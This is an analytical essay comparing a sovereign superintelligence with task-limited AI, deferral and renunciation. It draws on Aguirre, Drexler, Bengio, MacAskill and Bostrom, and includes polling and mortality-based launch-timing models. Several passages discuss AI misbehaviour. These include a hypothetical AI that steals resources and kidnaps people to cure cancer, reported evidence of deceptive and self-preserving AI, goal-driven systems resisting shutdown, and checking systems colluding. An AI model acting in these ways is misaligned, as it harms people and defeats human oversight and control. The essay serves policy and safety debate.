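Aguirre claims in his chapter that Tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants", and that by stopping there "we may lose surprisingly little". He offers three main reasons. First, people have barely begun to use the AI they have, and he quotes the economist Michael Webb's guess that GPT-4-level models could power 20 or 30 years of growth. Second, some of the most impressive scientific systems are narrow. One is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4. Third, the world already has millions of talented scientists who would do more with better tools.

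None of this measures how much of the total benefit would remain without an autonomous superintelligence. Webb was talking about economic growth, and AlphaFold solved one kind of problem. A better test is to ask, for each thing people hope to get from AI, whether it needs a machine with authority of its own or only one that is good at the work.

Aguirre makes his largest concession on medicine. He writes that "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases", and calls this a real drawback. The delay comes from his cap on computation, which would leave medical researchers with weaker and slower systems than they might have had. Drexler's world has no such cap, and he expects basic AI research to move fast there with little human guidance while people concentrate on supervising how AI is used. Aguirre's concession therefore counts against Tool AI in particular, but doesn't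 show that medicine needs a sovereign.

Drexler discusses an example from Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system ordered to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. He replies that nobody has to give all of cancer research to one machine. The field already consists of many jobs, from modelling cells to reviewing grant proposals, and different systems could do them. Patients, doctors and regulators would still decide what happens to human bodies. Drexler counts their approval as part of the task, and AI could make it better informed by describing each research plan's likely effects on people. A sovereign might save time by skipping some of these approvals, but many people would rather wait for them.

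Medical diagnosis provides some evidence that AI can be useful without having any authority. Suleyman reports that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO solved 85 per cent of the Case Challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which present a patient's symptoms and ask for the disease. He says human doctors solved about 20 per cent at best and needed many more expensive tests. The system diagnoses the cases it is given and doesn't decide how patients are treated. However, these are Microsoft's own figures, and published cases with known answers differ from the cases doctors see in a clinic. The result suggests that superhuman diagnosis doesn't require an autonomous superintelligence, but it doesn't show how much such diagnosis would improve patients' health.

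**Energy.** Suleyman predicts that AI will help make renewable power and storage cheap and abundant before 2040, but he gives no calculation for the date. He also expects AI to contribute to fusion. Better batteries, new materials and more efficient grids are design problems, and an oracle or a genie could work on them as well as a sovereign could. The decisions that require authority, such as where to put power lines and who pays for them, are political, and a sovereign could settle them sooner only by making them on people's behalf.

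**Science and mathematics.** Discovery requires proposing ideas and testing them, and the Scientist AI's research cycle shows how a machine could do much of this without having goals in the world. In some fields, people don't need to trust the machine because they can check its work. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that AI will increasingly write software together with a proof that the software works. A simple program can check such a proof, whatever wrote it. Checking is much harder for an experiment on living tissue, or for a theory whose consequences take decades to appear, but a sovereign would have to rely on the same evidence. It would differ in choosing for itself which questions to pursue, and it's hard to see why science needs a machine to do that when people can ask one for advice and make the choice themselves.

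Aguirre points out that coordination problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance persist partly because whoever acts first is put at a disadvantage. Sufficiently capable AI could model everyone's incentives, look for agreements that leave nearly all parties better off, and mediate between groups that distrust each other. Drexler adds that it could also enable inspections that let rival states prove they are keeping an agreement without revealing their other secrets.

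An agreement also has to hold when somebody gains by breaking it, and advice alone will not stop a cheat. States could act on what AI inspectors find, but they might be divided or afraid, or might lose interest after fifty years. Enforcement is the one item on the list where a sovereign's authority could add something that capability does not. Bengio and colleagues come close to granting this when they write that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one, since treaties can reduce that danger but cannot remove it.

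Even so, the defender could be a genie, if people commissioned it to guard against particular threats and could call it off.

Aguirre's claim holds up well against the case for a sovereign, at least for medicine, energy and science. It is weaker as a claim about his own Tool AI. He says people can probably manage such tools as long as they stay comparable to the most advanced systems of March 2025, when he was writing. If the hardest diseases can be cured only with much stronger tools, his assurance doesn't cover the tools needed for some of the benefits he promises. He could answer that people should wait longer for those cures, but then he would have to promise less than "almost everything".

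### Task-limited does not mean narrow

AI that does only set tasks can still need knowledge of many subjects to provide these benefits. AlphaFold suggests that knowledge of one subject is sometimes enough, but Drexler's translator needs broad knowledge of the world to do its one job well. Aguirre notes that cars also need extensive knowledge of the world before they become reliable enough to trust, even though driving looks like a narrow skill.

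Several of these writers therefore include some general ability in their proposals. Aguirre imagines developers using half of a fixed amount of computing power to build a general model and the other half to make it superhuman at a small range of tasks. Bengio and colleagues think specialised systems may be enough for most research for now. For problems that need a more creative generalist, they suggest training a specialist from a more powerful and general Scientist AI, so that it gains some of the general system's skill but has knowledge only of its own field.

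Suleyman argues that separate superintelligences for separate fields would be easier to contain, but a system built for one field may still need broad abilities. A medical system, for example, might have to understand hospital budgets, drug laws and why patients stop taking their pills. "Medical" would then describe its job more than its abilities. That job is what matters as long as the system's limits hold, but its abilities would matter more if those limits failed.

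### When a service becomes an agent

The main objection to all four proposals is that the wider a system's abilities, the less work it takes to turn it into an agent. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or capability tends to raise the other two, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. Bengio and colleagues explain how their own Scientist AI could be turned into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into its next question. Even without that loop, asking it for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", where CAI stands for comprehensive AI.

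The coal project could go from task-limited to autonomous AI without anyone building a new machine. The ministry might send the reviewing systems' reports straight to the systems that draft plans, then let the checking systems approve routine changes. Later it might let the arrangement renew every year unless somebody objects. Each component would still do a bounded task, but together they would pursue a goal over decades and adjust their own plans, and on most days no person would decide anything.

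Drexler argues that AI becomes dangerous under particular conditions, which designers can avoid. The classic worry is that almost any ambitious goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. He agrees that this is often true of systems that persistently pursue unlimited goals. A system with a deadline and a budget is different, because using more resources counts as doing the job worse. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he adds that animals care about survival because evolution removed those that didn't, whereas developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks.

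Bengio and colleagues disagree with Drexler about what current training methods select for. They argue that a model that learns by imitating human writing may pick up human drives along with human knowledge, and that further training to win users' approval rewards it for influencing people. They cite growing experimental evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in AI systems. If they are right, services built from such models could contain the agency that Drexler's design leaves out. Arbital's broomstick example is also a warning here, because the broomstick had a deadline too.

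Drexler's second safeguard doesn't require every component to be trustworthy. Systems with opposing roles, different training and restricted communication would check one another, which would make it hard for them to conspire. This is a good reply to the fear of collusion, but it works less well against faults that all the systems miss. Critics that learned from much the same data as the planners may overlook the same fault without conspiring, and no disagreement would reveal it. Drexler calls diversity among systems essential to independent checks, so his design depends on somebody continuing to fund that diversity.

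Drexler doesn't claim that the line between services and agents will hold by itself. A comprehensive set of AI services would include building dangerous agents, and would make them easier to build. Given how many people want AGI, he expects someone to create it "unless actively prevented", and he hopes that superintelligent security services will be ready by then. A world that meant to stop at task-limited AI would have to keep up that prevention indefinitely, despite market pressure.

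## The case for deferring without an end date

Those who favour open-ended deferral don't promise to prevent a launch for ever, which few people could do. They think humanity has no obligation to set a launch date and should first reach a position from which many good futures remain possible. Later generations can then decide whether to launch an autonomous superintelligence, and they may decide against it every time.

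### A place to stop and think

In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill calls that position a viatopia, a halfway stage in which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. He compares humanity to a teenager who can't yet choose a career but can see that an education will help with most careers.

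MacAskill prefers this to two other ways of thinking about the future. Utopians describe an ideal society and aim for it, but he points out that later generations have often found such ideals appalling. Others prefer to fix the most urgent problem, then the next. He has some sympathy with them, but expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and people will need a way to rank them. Someone who only fixes urgent problems can't say whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to make wiser decisions.

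MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls to describe a viatopia without describing its destination. Rawls listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds that to choose well, a society has to keep a wide range of futures possible, its people need to be able and motivated to examine their values, and better arguments should tend to win. He calls the list provisional.

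A world where AI only carries out set tasks could have nearly all the features of an acceptable final outcome. The doubtful one is a low risk of catastrophe, because somebody would have to keep stopping reckless launches.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the best kind of society would be. The long reflection resembles the stable period in MIRI's 2017 strategy. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia.

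Neither proposal implies that anyone will eventually launch an autonomous superintelligence. A debate about the best society would be pointless if it could end only one way, and neither proposal sets a date for ending it. MacAskill expects superintelligence and writes that the transition to it is already beginning, but the superintelligent systems could all be genies.

MacAskill's idea of viatopia is, however, a reason not to renounce a sovereign irrevocably too early. If it turned out that only a sovereign could bring about a near-best future, a society that had ruled one out would no longer be on track for it. The same reasoning counts against launching a sovereign before anyone knows what a near-best future is. Viatopia is still compatible with never launching one, provided people could have chosen otherwise and the world they keep improving is good enough.

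### Conditions without a date

In *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of his essay, Aguirre writes that if people want to go further, with strong safety guarantees and after a global dialogue, "that option continues to be ours to pursue".

Aguirre also runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose October 2025 petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, sets similar conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 70,000 people have signed, about 5,000 of them through a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

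The Statement makes both conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but not sufficient. Even if scientists agreed that a launch would be safe and the public supported it, a government could still refuse to allow it without breaking the terms. The Statement also doesn't name anyone to judge whether the conditions hold.

Its ban also covers much more than sovereigns. It defines superintelligence by performance alone, so the ban would outlaw a superintelligent oracle and delay even a world in which superintelligence only carries out set tasks.

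The signatories don't all want the same thing. Hardin (2026) collected some of their comments in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply requires adequate safety measures. Bengio describes what people must do to advance safely towards superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry, by contrast, sees no need to pursue it at all, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary". The blogger thezvi gives a reading closer to Russell's in his title, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

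That reading fits the text better, since a ban with conditions for lifting it is a deferral. Fry and Harari can sign because the text doesn't require anyone to build anything. People who want to wait and people who want to stop permanently can support the same ban until its conditions are met, when they would have to disagree about whether to lift it.

American legislators have since proposed a ban with no such conditions. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would pause other advanced AI only until a new federal department had written safety rules, so the bill combines renunciation with deferral. Even some supporters of the permanent ban seem to have a shorter period in mind. Swante Scholz, an engineer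 at Google DeepMind, welcomed a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

The bill has little chance in the present Congress. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that leaders of AI companies themselves called for a slowdown in 2026 so that regulation could catch up, which means they were asking for time rather than a permanent slowdown.

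### How many people mean "never"

A poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement shows how many Americans would go further than deferral. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and weighted the sample to match the population. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that far exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The description included supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

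Thirty per cent then said nobody should ever develop it. About 34 per cent, by subtraction, would allow it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent gave answers the firm classed as ambiguous, and 16 per cent accepted development under present conditions, including 5 per cent who wanted it as quickly as possible. The margin of error is 2.2 points on each figure, so the gap of about 4 points between "not until safe" and "never" is barely large enough to show which answer is more popular.

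The Future of Life Institute's publicity makes support for deferral hard to distinguish from support for renunciation. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) uses the combined 64 per cent as its headline figure, though its text mentions both answers. Hardin's announcement omits "never" and gives 64 per cent as the share who think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. It therefore counts almost a third of the sample, who chose renunciation, as supporters of deferral.

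People who knew more about current AI were more cautious. Among those who scored highest on the firm's questions about current systems, 72 per cent chose "never" or "not until safe", against 49 per cent of those who scored lowest. This is slight evidence that ignorance isn't the only reason for refusal, although knowing what today's systems can do is very different from understanding how a superintelligence would behave.

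Polls from 2026 distinguish less clearly between support for a pause and support for a permanent ban. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 per cent supported the Sanders–Casar bill and 25 per cent opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But the question combined the permanent ban with the temporary pause, so the result doesn't show how many voters would have backed the ban alone. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue, but the reported answers don't include "never".

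Support for stopping is much lower when surveys ask about AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed with YouGov wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 per cent rejected the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. Neither result conflicts with the 30 per cent, since someone can want better medical software and still want nobody to build a superintelligence.

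None of these polls distinguished a sovereign from a superintelligent genie. The 2025 description included machines that improve themselves and outmanoeuvre human organisations, so some people who answered "never" may have had something like a sovereign in mind and might have accepted an oracle.

### What an open option is worth

A simple calculation shows why someone might defer even if they think renunciation is better than launching today. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful launch is worth 100 points, a catastrophe 0, and a lasting task-limited world 85. A launch now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. There is an even chance that people will later learn this risk has fallen to 2 per cent, and otherwise it stays at 20 per cent.

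| | If the risk falls to 2 per cent | If the risk stays at 20 per cent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Renounce for good | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Defer, and launch only if the risk falls | 98 | 85 | 91.5 |

Launching now gives 80 in both columns because the risk is still 20 per cent on launch day. Deferral does best because people choose after learning more. Half the time they get good news, which makes a launch worth 13 points more than renunciation, so deferral gains an average of 6.5 points over renunciation.

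The harm from misuse or error that comes with keeping the option open must not exceed those 6.5 points. Any harm from the wait itself, such as the deaths in Bostrom's life-expectancy model, would count toward the same limit.

In this example, honest mistakes about the launch risk cannot erase the whole gain from deferring. Suppose a later generation always believes that the risk has fallen, even when it hasn't. Half the time, it then launches at a 20 per cent risk and gets 80 instead of 85. The average drops to 89, which is still better than renunciation.

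Misuse is a more serious problem for deferral. To keep a launch possible, a society may have to keep resources such as trained researchers, large stocks of chips or a nearly finished design. A reckless group might use them to launch early, at a risk of, say, 60 per cent, which would make the launch worth only 40. If renunciation would prevent such a launch, it is the better choice when the probability of one under deferral is above about 13 per cent. If the reckless launch is certain to end in catastrophe, that threshold falls to just over 7 per cent.

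Binding renunciation can therefore be better than deferral when the means of launching are dangerous to keep, but only if it removes those means or puts them out of reach. A ban that leaves the chips and researchers in place, and that the next parliament can repeal, has many of the same risks as deferral.

Renunciation also gives up less if a task-limited world is very good. If that world is worth 97 instead of 85, the option to launch later adds only half a point, and if it is worth more than 98, nobody should launch even after good news. Someone who believes that people would lose almost nothing by stopping at tools should therefore see little loss in giving up the option. But anyone who values the task-limited world at 60 should prefer even an immediate launch to renunciation, though waiting for news might be better than either.

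People might also learn something about their own values. Suppose that the launch risk stays at 20 per cent, but nobody yet knows whether a task-limited world is worth 71 or 99 in the long run. If the two are equally likely, renunciation is still worth 85 on average. A generation that found out before deciding would launch in the first case, for 80 points, and refuse in the second, for 99, which averages 89.5. A long reflection could produce this gain even if it didn't make the machines any safer.

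These figures assume that the news is reliable. In Bostrom's model of a launch decision that depends on safety tests, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 2 per cent risk would pass 98 times in 100, and one with a 20 per cent risk would pass 80. Someone who started with even odds between the two would need about 15 passes in a row to be 95 per cent sure of having the safer one. Bostrom accepts that such tests usually can't distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20, though they are better at identifying systems that are clearly terrible.

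He concludes that people who can test a system should adopt a policy of launching when the results are good enough and working on it further when they aren't, rather than choose a launch date. In most of his scenarios, this leads to a launch fairly soon. But the policy has no deadline, and delay would continue if the results stayed bad enough, so defenders of open-ended deferral can accept the policy while disputing his numbers.

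### When "not yet" becomes "never"

Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision. If they would refuse to launch no matter what the tests showed, a society that defers gets the same 85 points as one that renounces but still runs the risks of keeping the option open, so it would do better to renounce. If they would act on good results only half the time, the gain from deferring falls from 6.5 points to 3.25.

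He worries that a pause could become a permanent refusal. Governments might present a moratorium as a short break for safety work, but it could then turn into what he calls "a de facto permaban". They might also keep extending it without declaring it permanent.

One cause of repeated delay could be present bias, which means giving far too much weight to whatever is about to happen. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. With a constant discount rate, that hesitation would make sense only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50 per cent a minute, a rate that would be absurd in any other context. When a launch date arrives, people may likewise think "not today", set a new date, and postpone again when it comes.

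Delay could also go on forever without anyone being inconsistent. Suppose the people who control the decision in 2050 are healthy fifty-year-olds who want a launch in 2075, when the machine should be safer and they will need its medicine more. By 2075 they have retired, and a new group of healthy fifty-year-olds prefers 2100. If this repeats, no cohort orders a launch, even though every cohort wants one eventually. The very old and very ill, who would gain most from an early launch, never have enough influence to bring it about.

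Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent an indefinite delay. A leading company can't pause for long because its rivals would catch up. He is more concerned about a single dominant actor, or an international body free to choose the timing. A tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere else. He also expects a ban to last longer if it comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

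Competition can end a wise delay as easily as a foolish one, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to defer. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is tempted to speed up if the other slows down. He hopes they could still cooperate, because neither could speed up in secret for long and each would expect the other to respond. But if they cooperated well enough to defer a launch for as long as they liked, they would also remove the competitive pressure that Bostrom relies on to stop them procrastinating.

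The best reply to Bostrom is that repeated refusal may be correct. In the example, there is an even chance that the launch risk never falls, in which case people are right to refuse every time. We couldn't tell from a thousand years of refusals alone whether people had judged well or lost their nerve. We would also need to know whether they had examined the evidence and whether better evidence would have changed their minds. People who knew the task-limited world well might also value it at 99, and then even a 2 per cent launch risk would be too high.

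There is a fairly good answer to the worry about present bias. Someone who wants to swim but stays on the shore will regret it, whereas people who have taken their time to think about a launch and don't want one have nothing to regret. They might, however, rate their world highly because they have never known another.

Informed refusal is a weaker reply to the problem of successive cohorts. Each group of healthy fifty-year-olds could be perfectly informed and still choose the launch date that suits it best, at the expense of people who are already dying. Informed refusal is a good answer only if those who refuse also give proper weight to the people who lose by waiting.

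MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them, which would at least make each generation decide. Thomas Jefferson argued for a similar limit of 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, started under interim agreements. Negotiations for lasting agreements began after five years, and the new terms took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

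MacAskill recommends sunset clauses for questions that people aren't yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have, and perhaps for the governance of an AGI project. He doesn't apply them to a ban on superintelligence. A sunset clause would stop such a ban from becoming permanent through neglect, because supporters would have to make the case for it again every 20 years. But a deadlocked legislature might miss the renewal deadline, and a developer could then launch a superintelligence at a 20 per cent risk that nobody had agreed to accept.

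It would be safer to set fixed dates for the reviews and keep the ban in force until a review lifts it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep its ban in force until its two conditions are met, but it sets no deadline for checking whether they have been.

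## What never launching costs in lives and health

If superintelligence could save lives, then each year a ban stays in force, some people die who could have been saved. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. In his 2026 working paper, he calculates how much risk from launching superintelligence people should accept for a chance to prevent most of these deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does.

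Bostrom's calculation covers superintelligence in general and doesn't distinguish sovereigns from genies or oracles. By a launch he means putting a superintelligent system into large-scale use, so a world that used superintelligent genies for medicine would have launched in his sense, even if it never launched a sovereign.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. He then supposes that a superintelligence that works as intended would develop rejuvenation medicine, which would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy under a constant yearly risk is one divided by the risk, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

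In the simplest version, a launch either succeeds or, with probability x, kills everyone at once. People can then expect to live (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average with a launch now, and 40 more years without one. Launching therefore gives the longer life expectancy whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The general rule also allows for how good those years are:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

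Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. In the basic case, m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and the two weights are equal. If life were twice as good after a launch, the cut-off would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence raised people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, the cut-off would be 33 per cent with equal quality and 67 per cent with doubled quality.

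These figures are averages, so they don't show how the years of life are distributed. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. A launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the test, because it yields an average of 56 years per person instead of 40, but hardly anyone would agree to it. Bostrom doesn't treat 97 per cent as an acceptable risk for policy. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he spends most of the paper on more elaborate models.

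### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when the machine may be safer. Bostrom's timing model sets this gain against the deaths that occur during the wait. If the launch takes place t years from now, the average person can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The risk of launching today is p₀, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk.

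Bostrom's solution amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk every year, that threshold is about 19 per cent. One more year of research would then raise the chance of success from about 81 to 83 per cent, but the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, which cancels the gain.

The columns in this table show the risk of launching today, and the cells show how long Bostrom's model would have people wait.

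| Risk removed each year | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

The longest waits come when research makes slow but useful progress. Waits are shorter when research is very fast, because the danger is soon over, and when it is very slow, because people would die waiting for improvements too small to matter.

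Because m₀ is an average, the model also leaves out a conflict between old and young. Suppose, for simplicity, that each person's yearly risk of death stays constant until the launch. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, someone with eight years left would do best if the launch came when the risk from launching had fallen to 54 per cent, while someone with 60 years left would do best if it came at 13 per cent.

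Discounting changes the results more than anything else Bostrom adds. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing, and the cut-off for launching now rather than never drops from 97 to 44 per cent. Discounting can also have the opposite effect if life after a launch would be much better than life today, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If quality of life doubled, the cut-off would rise from 44 to 72 per cent.

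People may also value extra years less as they get more of them. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. Bostrom models this with a standard utility function, in which the value of a life grows with its length to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. This lowers the 72 per cent to about 61. For a system with a 50 per cent risk today and progress of 10 per cent a year, it lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

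Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, they reduce the risk at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. A starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent then justifies a pause of 1.3 years, because the risk falls much more slowly after that. He recommends moving quickly to AGI and then slowly towards full deployment.

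### When never launching is best

The word "never" appears in only one cell of the table because launching on a future date is better than never launching if the risk of failure on that date is below 97 per cent. With a constant yearly risk of death, people alive on that date would have another 40 years on average without a launch, just as people do today. If they launched, they could expect 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of success.

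Never launching is best only if the risk stays above the cut-off at every future date, because if it falls below the cut-off on any date, a plan to launch then is better. Discounting or a change in the quality of life moves the cut-off but doesn't change this condition.

Bostrom's timing model makes this condition very hard to meet. If researchers remove any fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, the risk approaches zero and must eventually fall below the cut-off. So in his tables for constant rates of progress, "never" appears only where there is no safety progress. Even then, the risk must be 99 per cent in the simplest version, or at least 50 per cent with a 3 per cent discount rate.

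Some of the waits are so long that they amount to never launching for everyone now alive. With the same discount rate, a starting risk of 99 per cent and progress of 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 825 years. At today's average death rate, fewer than ten of the world's eight billion people would still be alive at the launch.

Much depends on whether research can always reduce the risk further. Suppose the risk can never fall below 15 per cent, perhaps because nobody can test a superintelligence fully before it has real power. That would be no reason to renounce launching if the cut-off for acceptable risk were 97 per cent, but it would be decisive if the cut-off were 10 per cent. The cut-off depends on how long people would live without a launch.

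### If task-limited AI also improves medicine

Bostrom's figure of 40 years assumes that medicine stays roughly as good as it is now, which fits the frozen world but not one that keeps using task-limited AI. If medicine in such a world let people live an average of T more years, the cut-off would be 1 − T/1,400, the share of the 1,400 years that they would not have had anyway.

| Years left without a launch | Cut-off, all years valued equally | Cut-off, 3% discount rate |
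|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 44% |
| 200 | 86% | 12% |
| 700 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,260 | 10% | 0.3% |

Nobody knows which row describes a task-limited world, and the 1,400-year figure is no better established than the 200-year one. But the table shows that a launch is worth a large risk only if it adds a lot to what people could get by other means, however long they would live after it. With a 3 per cent discount rate, even medicine that gave people 200 years would remove most of the case for a dangerous launch, because a year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth of one today.

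Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing therapies "would lower the cost of waiting", and writes that they might come from specialised AI or from research unrelated to AI. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people could expect to be alive to benefit.

He also tests an extreme case in which mortality falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI is ready, before anyone launches it. The pauses get longer, though less than one might expect. In the scenario with four stages of safety progress, a 50 per cent starting risk justifies waiting 6.3 years instead of 1.3. With a 99 per cent starting risk, the wait grows from 6.3 years to about 26, or to 43 with a lower discount rate.

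These calculations suppose that people already live 1,400 years without a launch, but Bostrom also assumes that life after a launch is twice as good. Without that assumption, people would gain nothing from a launch, and the cut-off would be zero. Someone who thinks task-limited AI could match the longevity can still defend a launch on grounds of quality of life, but the cut-off then depends on how much better life would be. If both worlds offered 1,400 years, the cut-off would be 9 per cent if life after a launch were 10 per cent better, and 50 per cent if it were twice as good.

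Doubled quality of life is a reasonable guess when the alternative to a sovereign is life as it is now. It is much less plausible when the alternative is superintelligent genies, because they could also relieve pain, restore lost abilities and make goods cheap. A sovereign might organise society far better than people could with the genies' help, but that benefit would come more from better government than from better medicine.

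Delay is a better objection to relying on task-limited AI. Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer in his Tool AI world, and many people might die before they arrived. Suppose medicine in that world eventually gave people 1,260 years of life, but only after 20 years at today's death rate. The average person could then expect about 780 years, and the cut-off would rise from 10 to 44 per cent.

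That calculation assumes that a superintelligence would deliver its medicine on launch day. Bostrom assumes this too, although he doubts that near-AGI systems would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach the whole world. A superintelligence might shorten the trials by predicting their results, but somebody would still have to make the treatments and give them to eight billion people. If its medicine also took 20 years to arrive, the cut-off would return to about 10 per cent.

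The answer therefore differs between the two worlds of task-limited AI. In the set-task world, superintelligent genies can do the medical research, so T might be close to 1,400 and a sovereign would add few years of life. But launching the genies is also risky, and the comparison has to include that risk. If they had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gave people 1,260 years, a sovereign would offer a longer life expectancy as long as its own risk of killing everyone was below 19 per cent.

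The Tool AI world avoids more of that risk but might also gain much less from medicine. If tools that people can control could not solve ageing and added only 20 years to the present 40, the cut-off would be about 96 per cent. Bostrom's original argument would then hold almost unchanged, though it would support building superintelligence, not making it a sovereign.

### Extinction and economic growth

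Bostrom's review of earlier work includes Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which compares the risk of launching superintelligence with a background risk of extinction that ends once a launch succeeds. The aim is to maximise humanity's chance of surviving to realise its potential, so the model leaves out ordinary deaths from disease and old age.

The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success equals the yearly background risk. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and research removes 10 per cent of the remaining launch risk each year, people should wait until the launch risk is down to about 1 per cent. With the same rate of progress, Bostrom would have them launch at 19 per cent.

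The gap comes almost entirely from whether the loss being counted is a person's own death or human extinction. An average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, 25 times the 0.1 per cent background risk of extinction assumed here. People who care mainly about their own survival therefore have reason to launch much earlier than those who care mainly about humanity's. If the background risk were 1 per cent a year, Binder's answer would rise to about 9 per cent.

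Binder's model also supports a stronger argument against never launching than Bostrom's does. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, extinction is eventually certain, and almost any chance of success makes launching better than never launching. This conclusion holds only if nothing short of superintelligence can bring the background risk close to zero.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction from AI against the prosperity it could bring. Houlden's summary, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), describes the simplest version of his model. People switch on an AI that brings unusually fast economic growth and a constant yearly risk of extinction, then decide how long to leave it on. When they switch it off, both the growth and the added risk stop. This version has no population growth and a constant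 discount rate.

To illustrate the choice with invented figures, suppose each year of AI makes people 10 per cent richer and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Another year is worthwhile only if the extra income improves life by more than about 1 per cent. Suppose the first rise in income improves it by 1.6 per cent. If every later rise adds the same amount of well-being, people should leave the AI on for about 37 years, at a total extinction risk of 31 per cent. If each rise adds a tenth less well-being than the one before, they should switch it off after four years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

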